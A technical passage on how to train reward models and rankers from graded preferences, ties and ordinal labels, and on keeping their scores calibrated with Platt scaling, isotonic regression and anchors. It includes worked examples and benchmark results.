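Their weights are 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", so a "much better" pair has the same effect as if it were in the dataset three times. Other developers choose different numbers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 1, 3 and 10, and calls them margins although they multiply the loss.

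A soft target replaces the certain win with a probability q:

L = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d)

Afsharrad and colleagues use targets q of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades of preference, so a pair graded "better" counts as 0.85 of a win and 0.15 of a loss. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is the same rule with q = 0.5.

Suppose a model predicts a gap of 1 for a pair that the annotator called "better".

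| Rule | Loss at gap 1 | Gradient at gap 1 | Gradient at gap 3 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | 0.269, widens the gap | 0.047, widens | none |
| Margin 2 | 1.313 | 0.731, widens | 0.269, widens | none |
| Weight 2 | 0.627 | 0.538, widens | 0.095, widens | none |
| Soft target 0.85 | 0.463 | 0.119, widens | 0.103, narrows | 1.735 |

The derivative of the soft-target loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q. It is zero where σ(d) = q, so the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(q/(1 − q)), which is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 here. The derivatives of the other two losses, −(1 − σ(d − m)) and −w(1 − σ(d)), are negative at every gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. A margin of 2 makes the loss behave as if the gap were 2 smaller than it is, and the scores keep spreading after the gap has passed 2.

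When annotators disagree about a pair, each of these rules has a finite best gap, but the gaps differ. Suppose nine annotators call response A slightly better and the tenth calls response B much better. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of ln 9 = 2.20, which gives A a 90 per cent chance of winning, matching the votes. Weights of 1 and 3 reduce the odds from 9:1 to 9:3, or 75 per cent. Margins of 1 and 3 move the best gap to 3.08, or 96 per cent. Soft targets of 0.75 for A from the nine and 0.95 for B from the tenth average to 0.68 for A. Each remedy takes the strength of the preferences into account but makes the probabilities less well calibrated.

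The soft target is the easiest to interpret, but only if strength of preference means the share of people who would agree. Liu, Pan and colleagues recommend telling annotators this, so that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response. Without such an instruction, the strength of preference and the share who agree can differ, as they do for the nine annotators above. If nearly everyone prefers one response because the other has a small flaw, a soft target of 0.75 keeps the two scores too close together.

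If the assumption holds, finer grades help. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that such labels leave the expected loss unchanged and tighten a standard bound on overfitting. In their experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a win probability for each pair in a public dataset, which the researchers converted into labels with two, three or five levels. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs on which a reward model should give the better response the higher score, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 76.7 per cent with two levels to 80.2 with three and 81.0 with five. The Gemma model's rose from 82.4 to 85.8 with three levels and was the same with five. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were under half a point. The researchers drew the labels so that their average equalled the win probability.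 This guarantees that the assumption holds, but labels from human annotators might not satisfy it.

### A matched test of Bradley-Terry and regression

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, no public dataset had both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so developers could not easily tell which made better reward models. NVIDIA's researchers had annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness, and then choose among six grades of preference, three in each direction. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to make annotators look closely at small differences.

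Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, and removed pairs on which even these three differed by more than two grades. They also removed the 22 per cent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. These were in effect ties, produced by disagreement, since no annotator could choose a tie. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (a chance-corrected measure that penalises large disagreements most), rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise was automatic, because removing the judgements that disagree must increase agreement among the rest.

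All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating by minimising squared error.

| Training | RewardBench, started from Llama | RewardBench, started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

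In the first column, adding the margin to the plain loss did not improve the score, while adding the weight raised it by 1.2 points, almost to the level of regression. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of the preference. The evidence for this is weak, because with this many test pairs each score has a sampling error of about half a point. The gain from combining ratings and comparisons is similar in size, but it appears for all three pairwise losses.

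The researchers made their final model by extending the change in parameters from the regression model to the weighted model past the point where training had stopped. It scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the benchmark's public list on 1 October 2024. The steps after regression improved the ordering, but they did not preserve the regression model's helpfulness scale of 0 to 4. The scores the final model gave responses on the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.65.

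### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft targets are all ad hoc. None comes with a model of how an annotator picks a grade, and developers have to choose new numbers whenever the grades change. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, and apply it to the score gap. The model learns thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃ together with the scores, and

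P(grade k or stronger) = σ(d − tₖ)

P(exactly grade k) = σ(d − tₖ) − σ(d − tₖ₊₁)

The strongest grade has no higher threshold, so the second term disappears. The loss is the negative log probability of the grade the annotator chose. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferences in the other direction are −t₁, −t₂ and −t₃, and a score gap between −t₁ and t₁ corresponds to a tie.

For example, if the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the gap between the scores is 1, the model gives "much better" a probability of 12 per cent, "better" 26, "slightly better" 24 and a tie 20. The three "worse" grades share the remaining 18 per cent. If the annotator chose "better", the loss is −ln 0.258 = 1.35. This loss is lowest at a gap of 2.25, halfway between the second and third thresholds, so training on a "better" pair reduces the gap when it is larger than that. The loss always falls as the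 gap widens in the annotator's chosen direction only for "much better" and "much worse" pairs.

In terms of these formulas, the margin loss −ln σ(d − m) is the negative log-probability that the grade is "at least this strong", with m as the threshold. It lacks the second term, which would stop the gap of a "slightly better" pair from growing as large as that of a "much better" one. The margin loss is therefore an ordinal regression with hand-set thresholds and no upper limits, which makes it less arbitrary than the objection suggests.

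Learned thresholds can grow without limit. If the model places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 moves each gap further from the boundaries, and the loss approaches zero as that number grows. The thresholds did keep growing in training without a penalty. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also keeps the scores in a stable range.

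They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets with seven grades, and tested them on RewardBench and the similar RM-Bench, which gives twelve average scores per method. On average, the symmetric version beat the margin rule by 2.0 points, the weight rule by 1.8 and soft targets by 4.3. In seven of the twelve cases, it beat all three hand-set rules. None of the three was reliably the best, with the weight rule leading in five cases, the margin rule in four and soft targets in three.

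Every result comes from a single random seed, so some of the wins may be due to chance. When the researchers randomly moved between a quarter and all of the training grades up or down by one level, one model's RewardBench average ranged from 80.8 to 84.6, against 84.3 with the original grades. They regard this variation as noise and the result as evidence of robustness, but only one of the seven wins was larger than the 3.8-point range. The highest average came from the run in which every grade was wrong by one level, except some at the ends of the scale. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference, so the exact grades seem to contribute little to pairwise accuracy.

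Grades matter more if the model has to predict how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 30 per cent of the time and came within one grade 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to the finished scores of models trained with the hand-set rules. The best of these reached 16 and 49 per cent, so thresholds added afterwards could not recover the information about preference strength, at least on this dataset.

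The paper also reports that wrongly ordered pairs had an average gap of 3.83 under the plain loss and 0.50 under ordinal regression. The penalty on the thresholds makes all gaps smaller, including those of correctly ordered pairs, so this comparison is less informative than it looks. The number of errors, which does not depend on the scale of the scores, fell from 433 to 282.

Ordinal regression still needs some hand-set numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues had to tune the penalty strength for each model and dataset, with good values between 0.1 and 5, and choose a separate learning rate for the thresholds. They also excluded checkpoints from periods when the thresholds were moving rapidly. Using a weight adds one multiplication and nothing that can become unstable. For a developer who only needs the right order, that simplicity probably matters more than an advantage of about two points measured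 with one seed.

### Letting a model set the margin

Annotators often record only which response won, but a developer can still compute a margin for each pair. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) computes it from the reward model's confidence. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the margin to the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The reward model can estimate these probabilities because it starts out as a language model, and an additional loss on the text of the responses preserves this ability during training.

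The margin is large when the language model gives the annotator's preferred response a much higher probability than the rejected one, and negative when it gives the rejected response the higher probability. Training therefore pushes scores apart most strongly on pairs where the label matches the model's probabilities, and less where it doesn't. This helps if the conflicting labels are mistakes, but it also weakens the labels that would correct the model's errors.

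On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.4 with the plain loss, 88.2 with margins from GPT-4o and 90.5 with its own margins. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, the corresponding scores were 66.8, 66.2 and 68.1. On judgements of whether role-played characters stayed true to their background, the margin alone raised accuracy from 56.5 to 65.0 per cent, and adding the text loss raised it further to 68.6.

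### Models with ties as a third outcome

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so public chatbot arenas have often counted a tie as half a win for each side, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes. Statisticians developed two fuller ways of handling ties decades ago.

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges cannot perceive small differences, and declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. The probabilities are

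P(i beats j) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α)

where d is i's score minus j's. This is the symmetric threshold model with a single threshold, and its loss for a win is the margin loss with m = α. A fixed margin therefore has a sound statistical basis if annotators could choose a tie and the loss includes the ties.

Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. The odds of i beating j should stay at e^d whether or not ties are possible, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives

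P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(i beats j)

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assume that two equally good items tie half the time, which means α = ln 3 in the first model and ν = 1 in the second. At a gap of 1 the models then give:

| Model | Better item wins | Tie | Worse item wins | Better item's share of decided pairs |
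|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73% | – | 27% | 73% |
| Rao-Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% | 81% |
| Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% | 73% |

The last column shows when it is safe to drop ties. If judges behave as Davidson assumed, the decided pairs still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and dropping ties only loses data. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties makes the better item look too strong, and a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 1.47.

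Forcing judges to pick a winner has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that the plain loss learns gaps that are too small if judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random when they would rather declare a tie. With α = ln 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77. Neither effect changes the order of the items, so a test of pairwise accuracy would not reveal the distortion.

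Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to a language model itself, basing each response's score on how much more probable training has made it. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and used an automatic quality measure to pick the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in quality as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version as the winner, lowered translation quality. Adding them through the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model did not, and it kept the language model closer to its starting point. Dropping the ties did just as well on quality, so the results are a good argument against treating near-ties as wins but give little reason to prefer a tie model to leaving them out.

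Liu, Ge and Zhu also derived a correction for datasets without ties, which they describe as a form of adaptive margin. It raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. That model started barely above chance, so the gain may not carry over to a well-trained one. For their tests with ties, the researchers had no human tie labels and used two language models to label a dataset of over 160,000 pairs. One labelled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge.

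Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that reward models do not need a tie model, because their purpose is to score responses, not to predict how often judges will declare a tie. They trained on 32,768 pairs with soft targets and varied the share of ties, each with a target of 0.5. Replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the untied pairs with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than two points. With only ties, accuracy fell below 50 per cent, as expected, because giving every response the same score minimises the loss. A tie therefore seems to be about as useful for training as a win, provided there are enough wins to establish which responses should score higher.

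A tie model can also do worse than the simple rules. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with dropping ties, splitting them between the two sides, and counting them as a win for both. Davidson's model fitted the data clearly worse than all three, which the paper calls unexpected.

### Matching the rule to the label

If several people judged each pair, a natural soft target q is the share who preferred the first response. With four votes out of five, q is 0.8 and the loss is lowest when the score gap is 1.39. The loss equals the ordinary Bradley-Terry negative log-likelihood of the five votes, divided by five, so the developer doesn't have to make up a target. Unanimous votes still push the gap towards infinity, but a developer can prevent this by adding one imaginary vote to each side.

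A single annotator's grade measures how much better one response is, not how many annotators preferred it. Ordinal regression suits such grades best when there are enough examples of each grade to place the thresholds and the predicted strength will be used. Where only the order matters, weighting each pair's loss by its grade is simpler and did better in the one closely matched test. In that test, a fixed margin did no better than the plain loss when training started from Llama, and it spreads the scores more. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy, but mainly on clearly different responses, where its reward model was already most accurate. In the main helpfulness test, the model correctly ordered 81 per cent of "significantly better" pairs and 55 per cent of "negligibly better" ones.

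Pairs formed from ordinal labels come without a judgement of how much better one item is, but a developer might use the difference between the labels instead. In the HelpSteer2 data, the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the direct preference. However, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal ratings, and the researchers' early attempts to train Bradley-Terry models on converted ratings gave poor results. Using the difference as a weight or margin also treats the levels as evenly spaced. Learned thresholds avoid this only if each combination of levels has its own category, because a single category for "one level apart" would treat all neighbouring levels alike.

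If a judge compared two items and called them equally good, the tie can be modelled with a soft target of 0.5 in the loss, or as the middle category of a threshold model if the dataset also grades how much better one item is. It is still safer to drop pairs that merely share an ordinal label.

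## Keeping scores on a fixed scale

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the gaps between scores, however a developer forms and weights the pairs, but a grader has to return a level on a fixed scale. When labels are noisy, training on this loss alone often produces definite gaps, but they rarely match the distances between levels.

### What the loss alone converges to

Suppose there are two levels, 0 and 1, and the first of two essays has level 1 with probability η₁ and the second with probability η₂. If the labels are independent given the essays, the first essay has the higher label with probability η₁(1 − η₂), and the second with probability η₂(1 − η₁). The loss leaves out ties, so it is lowest when the predicted probability equals the first essay's share of the untied pairs:

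σ(s₁ − s₂) = η₁(1 − η₂) / [η₁(1 − η₂) + η₂(1 − η₁)]

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂) turns each probability into odds, o = η/(1 − η). The right-hand side becomes o₁/(o₁ + o₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with odds as the strengths. The best unbounded score is therefore the log-odds of the higher level plus a constant:

s = ln(η/(1 − η)) + c

For essays with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the odds are 9 and 1. The best gap between their scores is ln 9 = 2.20, and the first essay has the higher label in 90 per cent of untied pairs. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) gives the target as the probability that one label is higher than the other, which would be 45 per cent here. That does not account for ties, which make up half of all pairs in this example.

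With two noisy levels, then, the loss determines everything about the probabilities except one constant. A correct ranking requires less, because any strictly increasing function of η gives the best possible order, as *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) explains.

With three levels, a single score per essay may not fit all the pairs. Suppose essay A is always at level 1, essay B is at level 0 or 2 with equal chance, and essay C is at level 0 or 1 with equal chance. A and B beat each other equally often, so they should have the same score. But A never loses to C, while B loses a third of its untied comparisons with C. No three scores fit all three pairs, so minimizing the loss gives a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

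If the model can tell the levels apart perfectly, the log-odds are infinite, so the gaps between scores grow without limit, though slowly. For example, if two scores start equal and are trained directly as parameters with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between them is about 5.3 after 1,000 steps and 9.9 after 100,000.

The overall level of the scores can also drift. Each update to the shared parameters may shift every score a little, and the loss does not correct the shift. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, trained networks on a web search dataset for 100,000 steps. The average score drifted to the order of 10 with the pairwise logistic loss and to the order of 1,000 with the softmax loss, which compares all the items for a query at once and also depends only on score differences. When scores are large, rounding can erase small gaps between them.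 In bfloat16, a number format common in neural network training, neighbouring values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so a gap of 1 can disappear.

Google's search advertising system trains continuously on new clicks. A model trained for five months with the softmax loss alone had an average predicted click rate 99.6 per cent below that of the existing model. Its ranking was also worse, with an AUC (the chance that a clicked ad scores higher than an unclicked one) 1.8 per cent lower. Rescaling the scores afterwards corrected the average click rate but could not fix the ranking.

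### Bounded scores

One way to stop the drift is to use a score that cannot leave the label scale. A grader that predicts a probability pₘ for each level m can use the expected level, Σ m pₘ, as its score. *REC-CBM* does this when it adds the pairwise loss to cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the true level. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

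With levels 0 and 1, the expected level is the probability of level 1, so essays with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 should have scores 0.4 apart. The pairwise loss treats that gap as a σ(0.4), or 60 per cent, chance that the first essay ranks higher when their levels differ, but the true chance is 90 per cent. Its gradient with respect to the gap is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so it pushes the scores further apart even though both are correct. Even the widest possible gap, 1, gives only 73 per cent, so the loss alone would drive the scores to 1 and 0.

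Cross-entropy counteracts this push. Suppose the dataset consists of many labels for these two essays, and training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λ times the average pairwise loss.

| Weight λ on the pairwise loss | Score of the 0.9 essay | Score of the 0.5 essay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.485 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.376 |
| Pairwise loss only | 1 | 0 |

The essay at 0.5 moves further because cross-entropy is flatter near the middle of the scale. A moderately weighted pairwise term therefore distorts scores most for essays whose grade is uncertain, where a grader most needs an accurate score.

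### What a temperature can and cannot repair

The gap can be divided by a temperature τ before the logistic function is applied, so the loss becomes −ln σ(d/τ). With τ = 0.182, a gap of 0.4 gives a predicted win rate of 90 per cent, and the loss no longer pushes the two essays apart. But the same gap can correspond to different win rates. Essays with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 are also 0.4 apart, and the better one gets the higher label 84 per cent of the time when their labels differ. For 0.99 and 0.59, the figure is 99 per cent. With a single temperature, the prediction is 90 per cent for all three pairs, because the temperature changes the steepness of the curve but cannot turn differences in probability into differences in log-odds.

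For an unbounded score, a temperature τ only changes the unit: the best scores become τ times the log-odds, and adding a constant to all of them still leaves the loss unchanged. *OneRank* (2026), a recommender system, divides the scores by a temperature in its softmax loss but not in its cross-entropy. The temperature then matters, because at a low value the softmax loss favours smaller gaps between scores than cross-entropy does.

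A temperature also changes the strength of the loss, since the gradient is (1 − σ(d/τ))/τ. At a gap of 0, lowering τ from 1 to 0.182 raises the gradient from 0.5 to 2.75. A developer who changes the temperature therefore has to retune the loss weight.

### How label frequencies move the middle level

Even without noise, a bounded score can end up in the wrong place. Take levels 0, 1 and 2, a score confined to the range 0 to 2, and a model that tells the levels apart perfectly. Level 2 is three times as common as level 0. Every pair pushes level 0 down or level 2 up, so these two levels reach 0 and 2. Level 1 settles at a score x that balances its pairs with level 0 against its pairs with level 2:

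1 − σ(x) = 3 × (1 − σ(2 − x))

Writing u for eˣ turns this into 3u² + 2u − e² = 0, which gives u = 1.27 and x = 0.24. Pairwise accuracy is still perfect, but a grader that rounds the score to the nearest level would mark every level 1 essay as 0. The frequency of level 1 doesn't affect x, because it multiplies both sides of the equation.

If levels 0 and 2 were equally common, x would be 1. As level 2 becomes more common, x falls, reaching 0 when level 2 is (1 + e²)/2, or about 4.2, times as common as level 0. At that ratio and above, levels 0 and 1 share a score, so their order is lost as well.

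A low temperature fixes most of this. Level 1 settles at 0.86 with τ = 0.25 and at 0.95 with τ = 0.1, because the loss barely pushes a pair further apart once its gap is well above the temperature. But a low temperature also makes training more sensitive to wrong labels. With τ = 0.1, a mislabelled pair that the model has placed 1 apart produces a gradient of about 10, compared with 0.73 without a temperature.

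### Adding a loss on the labels

The usual remedy is to add a loss that compares each score with its own label. In 2010, D. Sculley proposed a weighted sum of a regression loss and a ranking loss. According to Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Sculley found that the order was generally no worse than with the ranking loss alone, and that the regression sometimes improved. Twitter later used a sum of this kind to predict clicks in its timeline.

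The ranking loss can help even when the aim is to predict clicks. *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) describes a gradient-based explanation. If only 1 per cent of items get a click, a model soon predicts about 0.01 for nearly everything, and cross-entropy gives an unclicked item a gradient of only 0.01. The pairwise loss gives the same item a gradient of 0.5 when it has the same score as a clicked one, so the model keeps learning from unclicked items.

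The choice of added loss affects how closely scores stay on the scale. Suppose levels 0, 1 and 2 make up 20, 20 and 60 per cent of a batch, and the model again tells them apart perfectly. With cross-entropy, the score for level 1 stays at exactly 1 as long as λ is below about 2.6, because moving any probability away from the correct level immediately raises the loss. Squared error is flat at the correct value, so a small shift barely raises it, and with λ = 1 the score for level 1 settles at 0.85. Cross-entropy therefore holds the scale better for a grader with a few cleanly labelled levels, though with noisy labels it also lets scores shift, as it did for the essays at 0.9 and 0.5.

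### Separate outputs and anchor items

A model can avoid some of the conflict by having two output layers on shared hidden layers. One is trained on the labels and returns the prediction, while the other is trained with the ranking loss and discarded after training. The ranking loss then improves the shared features without directly changing the predictions, but the predictions may not follow the order that the discarded layer learned.

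An anchor is an item with a known level and a fixed score. Yan and colleagues add an imaginary item with score 0 to every query. Under the pairwise loss, each real item with score s adds −ln σ(s) if it is labelled above the anchor and −ln σ(−s) if it is labelled below. With two levels, these added terms are exactly the cross-entropy loss of a logistic regression. Under the softmax loss, an anchor with label y₀ makes an item's best score ln(y/y₀), where y is the item's expected label, so the developer can recover y as y₀eˢ.

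Three levels need two anchors, for example at scores of 0.5 and 1.5. A level 1 essay should score above the lower anchor and below the higher one, and the sum of the two loss terms is lowest at a score of 1. A level 2 essay should score above both, so the loss pushes its score up without limit, and the ends of the scale still need a bound.

Yan and colleagues compared these methods on two web search datasets with labels from 0 to 4. They measured order with NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 when the ranking is perfect, and they measured scale with mean squared error. Platt scaling adjusts the scores after training.

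| Training | Web30K: order | Web30K: error | Istella: order | Istella: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.4956 | 0.546 | 0.6786 | 0.124 |
| Softmax loss | 0.5002 | 67,300 | 0.6978 | 16,800,000 |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.5002 | 0.553 | 0.6978 | 0.137 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0.4977 | 0.571 | 0.6838 | 0.278 |
| Two output layers | 0.5005 | 0.541 | 0.6914 | 0.149 |
| Softmax loss with an anchor | 0.5010 | 0.559 | 0.6990 | 0.135 |

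The large errors in the second row come from drift in the scores. On Istella, where 96 per cent of labels are 0, a model that gives every page the average label would have an error of about 0.25, based on the label frequencies. The model trained on the sum of the two losses did no better, although it ordered the pages fairly well.

When the researchers varied the settings, the sum of the two losses gave a wide range of compromises between order and scale. The model with two output layers usually stayed close to the best scale, and the anchor stayed close to the best order. Google's advertising system used the sum, with cross-entropy as the second loss. AUC rose by 0.9 per cent, and the company regards a rise of 0.5 per cent as very significant. The average predicted click rate did not change.

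### Losses with a shared optimum

Two losses conflict when different scores minimise them. The softmax loss is lowest when eˢ, where s is the score, is proportional to the click probability. For items with click probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the scores should then differ by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when they differ by the log-odds gap of 2.20. The pairwise logistic loss is also lowest at 2.20, so it can share an optimum with cross-entropy if both use the same unbounded score and the labels are independent and have two levels. The conflict between softmax and cross-entropy is small when clicks are rare. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, the gap is 1.61 for softmax and 1.65 for cross-entropy.

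Bai and colleagues remove the conflict by changing the softmax loss. Their regression-compatible ranking loss replaces eˢ with σ(s), which gives

−(1/C) Σ yᵢ ln[σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a clicked item and 0 otherwise, and C is the number of clicked items. This term is lowest when the predicted probabilities σ(s) are proportional to the true ones. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 satisfy it, and so do 0.72 and 0.4. Cross-entropy then selects 0.9 and 0.5, so the sum has one optimum at which both parts are as low as they can be.

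The tests used three search datasets, with all labels above 0 merged into one level. Each cell gives NDCG and then cross-entropy, for which lower is better.

| Training | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.463 / 0.600 | 0.685 / 0.430 | 0.656 / 0.061 |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.458 / 0.610 | 0.699 / 0.504 | 0.684 / 0.063 |
| Cross-entropy plus softmax loss | 0.467 / 0.624 | 0.701 / 0.463 | 0.686 / 0.064 |
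| Cross-entropy plus compatible loss | 0.468 / 0.603 | 0.705 / 0.419 | 0.690 / 0.063 |

The compatible loss gave the best order on all three datasets and had lower cross-entropy than the ordinary sum. Its gains in order over the sum were small, between 0.0015 and 0.0042. The paper states that the method consistently beat Platt scaling on measures of scale, but Platt scaling had slightly lower cross-entropy on Istella, 0.0628 against 0.0634. The researchers chose the models trained on cross-entropy alone by their cross-entropy and the models trained on combined losses by their order, which exaggerates the differences between them.

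A larger test used YouTube's search system, which was trained with cross-entropy to predict clicks and had later stages that depended on those predictions. Adding the softmax loss improved NDCG by 0.15 per cent but made the click predictions worse on both measures. The compatible loss improved NDCG by 0.13 per cent, raised one measure of click prediction by 0.22 per cent and left cross-entropy almost unchanged. In a live test with millions of users, the share of searches that led to a click rose by 0.66 per cent, and YouTube adopted the compatible loss.

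A grader with several levels can get the same property from its predicted probabilities. Instead of applying the logistic function to a gap between expected levels, it can calculate the probability that essay i has a higher level than essay j, assuming independent labels, and use

L = −ln [P(i higher) / (P(i higher) + P(j higher))]

If the predicted probabilities are correct, this pairwise probability is too, and the loss does not push them apart. For example, essays at 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. With two levels, the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss on log-odds. With more levels, it is no longer a Bradley-Terry loss, but it can represent essays A, B and C from the earlier example, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores could.

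A shared optimum removes the conflict only if the model can reach that optimum. Menon and colleagues point out that when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, the version that orders items best may not be the one that predicts those probabilities best.

### Calibration after training

Developers can also train for order first and fit a curve from scores to labels afterwards. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a·s + b) matches the labels as well as possible, where s is the score. For ordinal levels, developers can fit a straight line, a·s + b, instead. Both methods preserve the order of the scores if a is positive.

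Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, whatever its shape. Suppose six essays, sorted from lowest to highest score, have levels 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 2. The method averages neighbours that are in the wrong order and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. This creates ties, which a developer can break with the original scores. The method can also overfit at the top. If the highest-scoring essay in the sample has level 2, every later essay with a higher score also gets 2, based on that one label.

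Menon and colleagues prove that this two-step approach recovers the true probabilities if the order is the best possible. The score is then an increasing function of the true probability, and the only such function that is calibrated everywhere leaves the probability unchanged.

The evidence that the ranking loss itself contributes much is weaker. On a dataset of news articles, ranking followed by isotonic regression had a squared error of 0.0419, against 0.0557 for Sculley's combined loss. But ordinary logistic regression followed by isotonic regression reached 0.0423, so nearly all the gain came from isotonic regression. On hospital records, the three methods' squared errors were within 0.0001 of one another.

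A curve fitted afterwards can undo distortion as long as the levels' scores are still in the right order. In the example where level 1 settled at 0.24, isotonic regression would map that score back to exactly 1. Once level 2 is more than 4.2 times as common as level 0, levels 0 and 1 share a score and no curve can separate them.

Calibration after training also needs fewer labels than retraining. *Explain then Rank* adjusted a text-ranking model using two datasets, with 97 and 48 labelled training queries. Platt scaling reduced squared error from 0.77 to 0.68 on one and from 1.82 to 1.46 on the other, without changing the order. Retraining the same model with an anchored softmax loss gave errors of 0.72 and 1.87 and made the order worse on both. But when each relevance level was given equal weight, Platt scaling reduced the average error on the larger dataset only from 1.21 to 1.14, and retraining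 did slightly better, at 1.09. Most of the labels were 0, so much of the apparent gain came from predicting that label more accurately.

A single curve fails when the same score means different things for different queries. This happened at eBay, where Hallman, in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, describes an advertising model trained on pairs. Within a query it ranked items well, but across queries its AUC was over 10 per cent lower than that of a model trained to predict individual sales. Hallman therefore discarded the pairwise scores and kept only each item's rank r within its query. A small logistic regression combined the rank with the predicted sale probability p:

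logit(final p) = α × logit(p) + βᵣ

Here logit means log-odds, and training learns α and a separate βᵣ for each rank. In live tests against eBay's earlier system, an updated sales model alone raised ad revenue by 1.35 per cent but lowered a measure of ranking quality by 1.10 per cent. With the ranks added, revenue rose by 1.52 per cent and ranking quality by 0.47 per cent. The two tests ran separately, so the difference between them only roughly estimates the ranks' contribution. On offline data, the average percentage error in predicted probabilities was about 35 per cent higher with the ranks added than with the sales model alone.

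Another solution is to let the curve depend on the query. Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026), in *MLPlatt*, fit a small neural network that receives the score and information about the search, such as the phrase and the user's device, but nothing about the item. A penalty discourages the output from falling as the score rises. In a sample of searches from the online shop Allegro, the network changed the order of items in 2.2 per cent of searches without the penalty and in none with a penalty weight of 1. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* also gives the network information about the items, so two items in the same search can have different curves, which may reorder them.

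On Allegro's data, the average calibration error within each type of device was 0.0277 with Platt scaling, 0.0263 with isotonic regression and 0.0021 with the new method. Rankers trained with the regression-compatible loss had errors of about 0.038 and a slightly worse order. Most of the difference comes from the information about the search, which the researchers did not use to recalibrate the jointly trained rankers, so this isn't strong evidence against joint training. A more flexible curve isn't always safer. On a second dataset, from AliExpress, isotonic regression had an error of 0.0709, against 0.0056 for Platt scaling.

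LinkedIn also calibrates its search scores after training. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that letting the calibration curve depend on an item's position in the results raised the AUC of click predictions for job search from 0.670 to 0.710. A single increasing curve could not have raised the AUC, because it would have kept the scores in the same order and AUC depends only on order.

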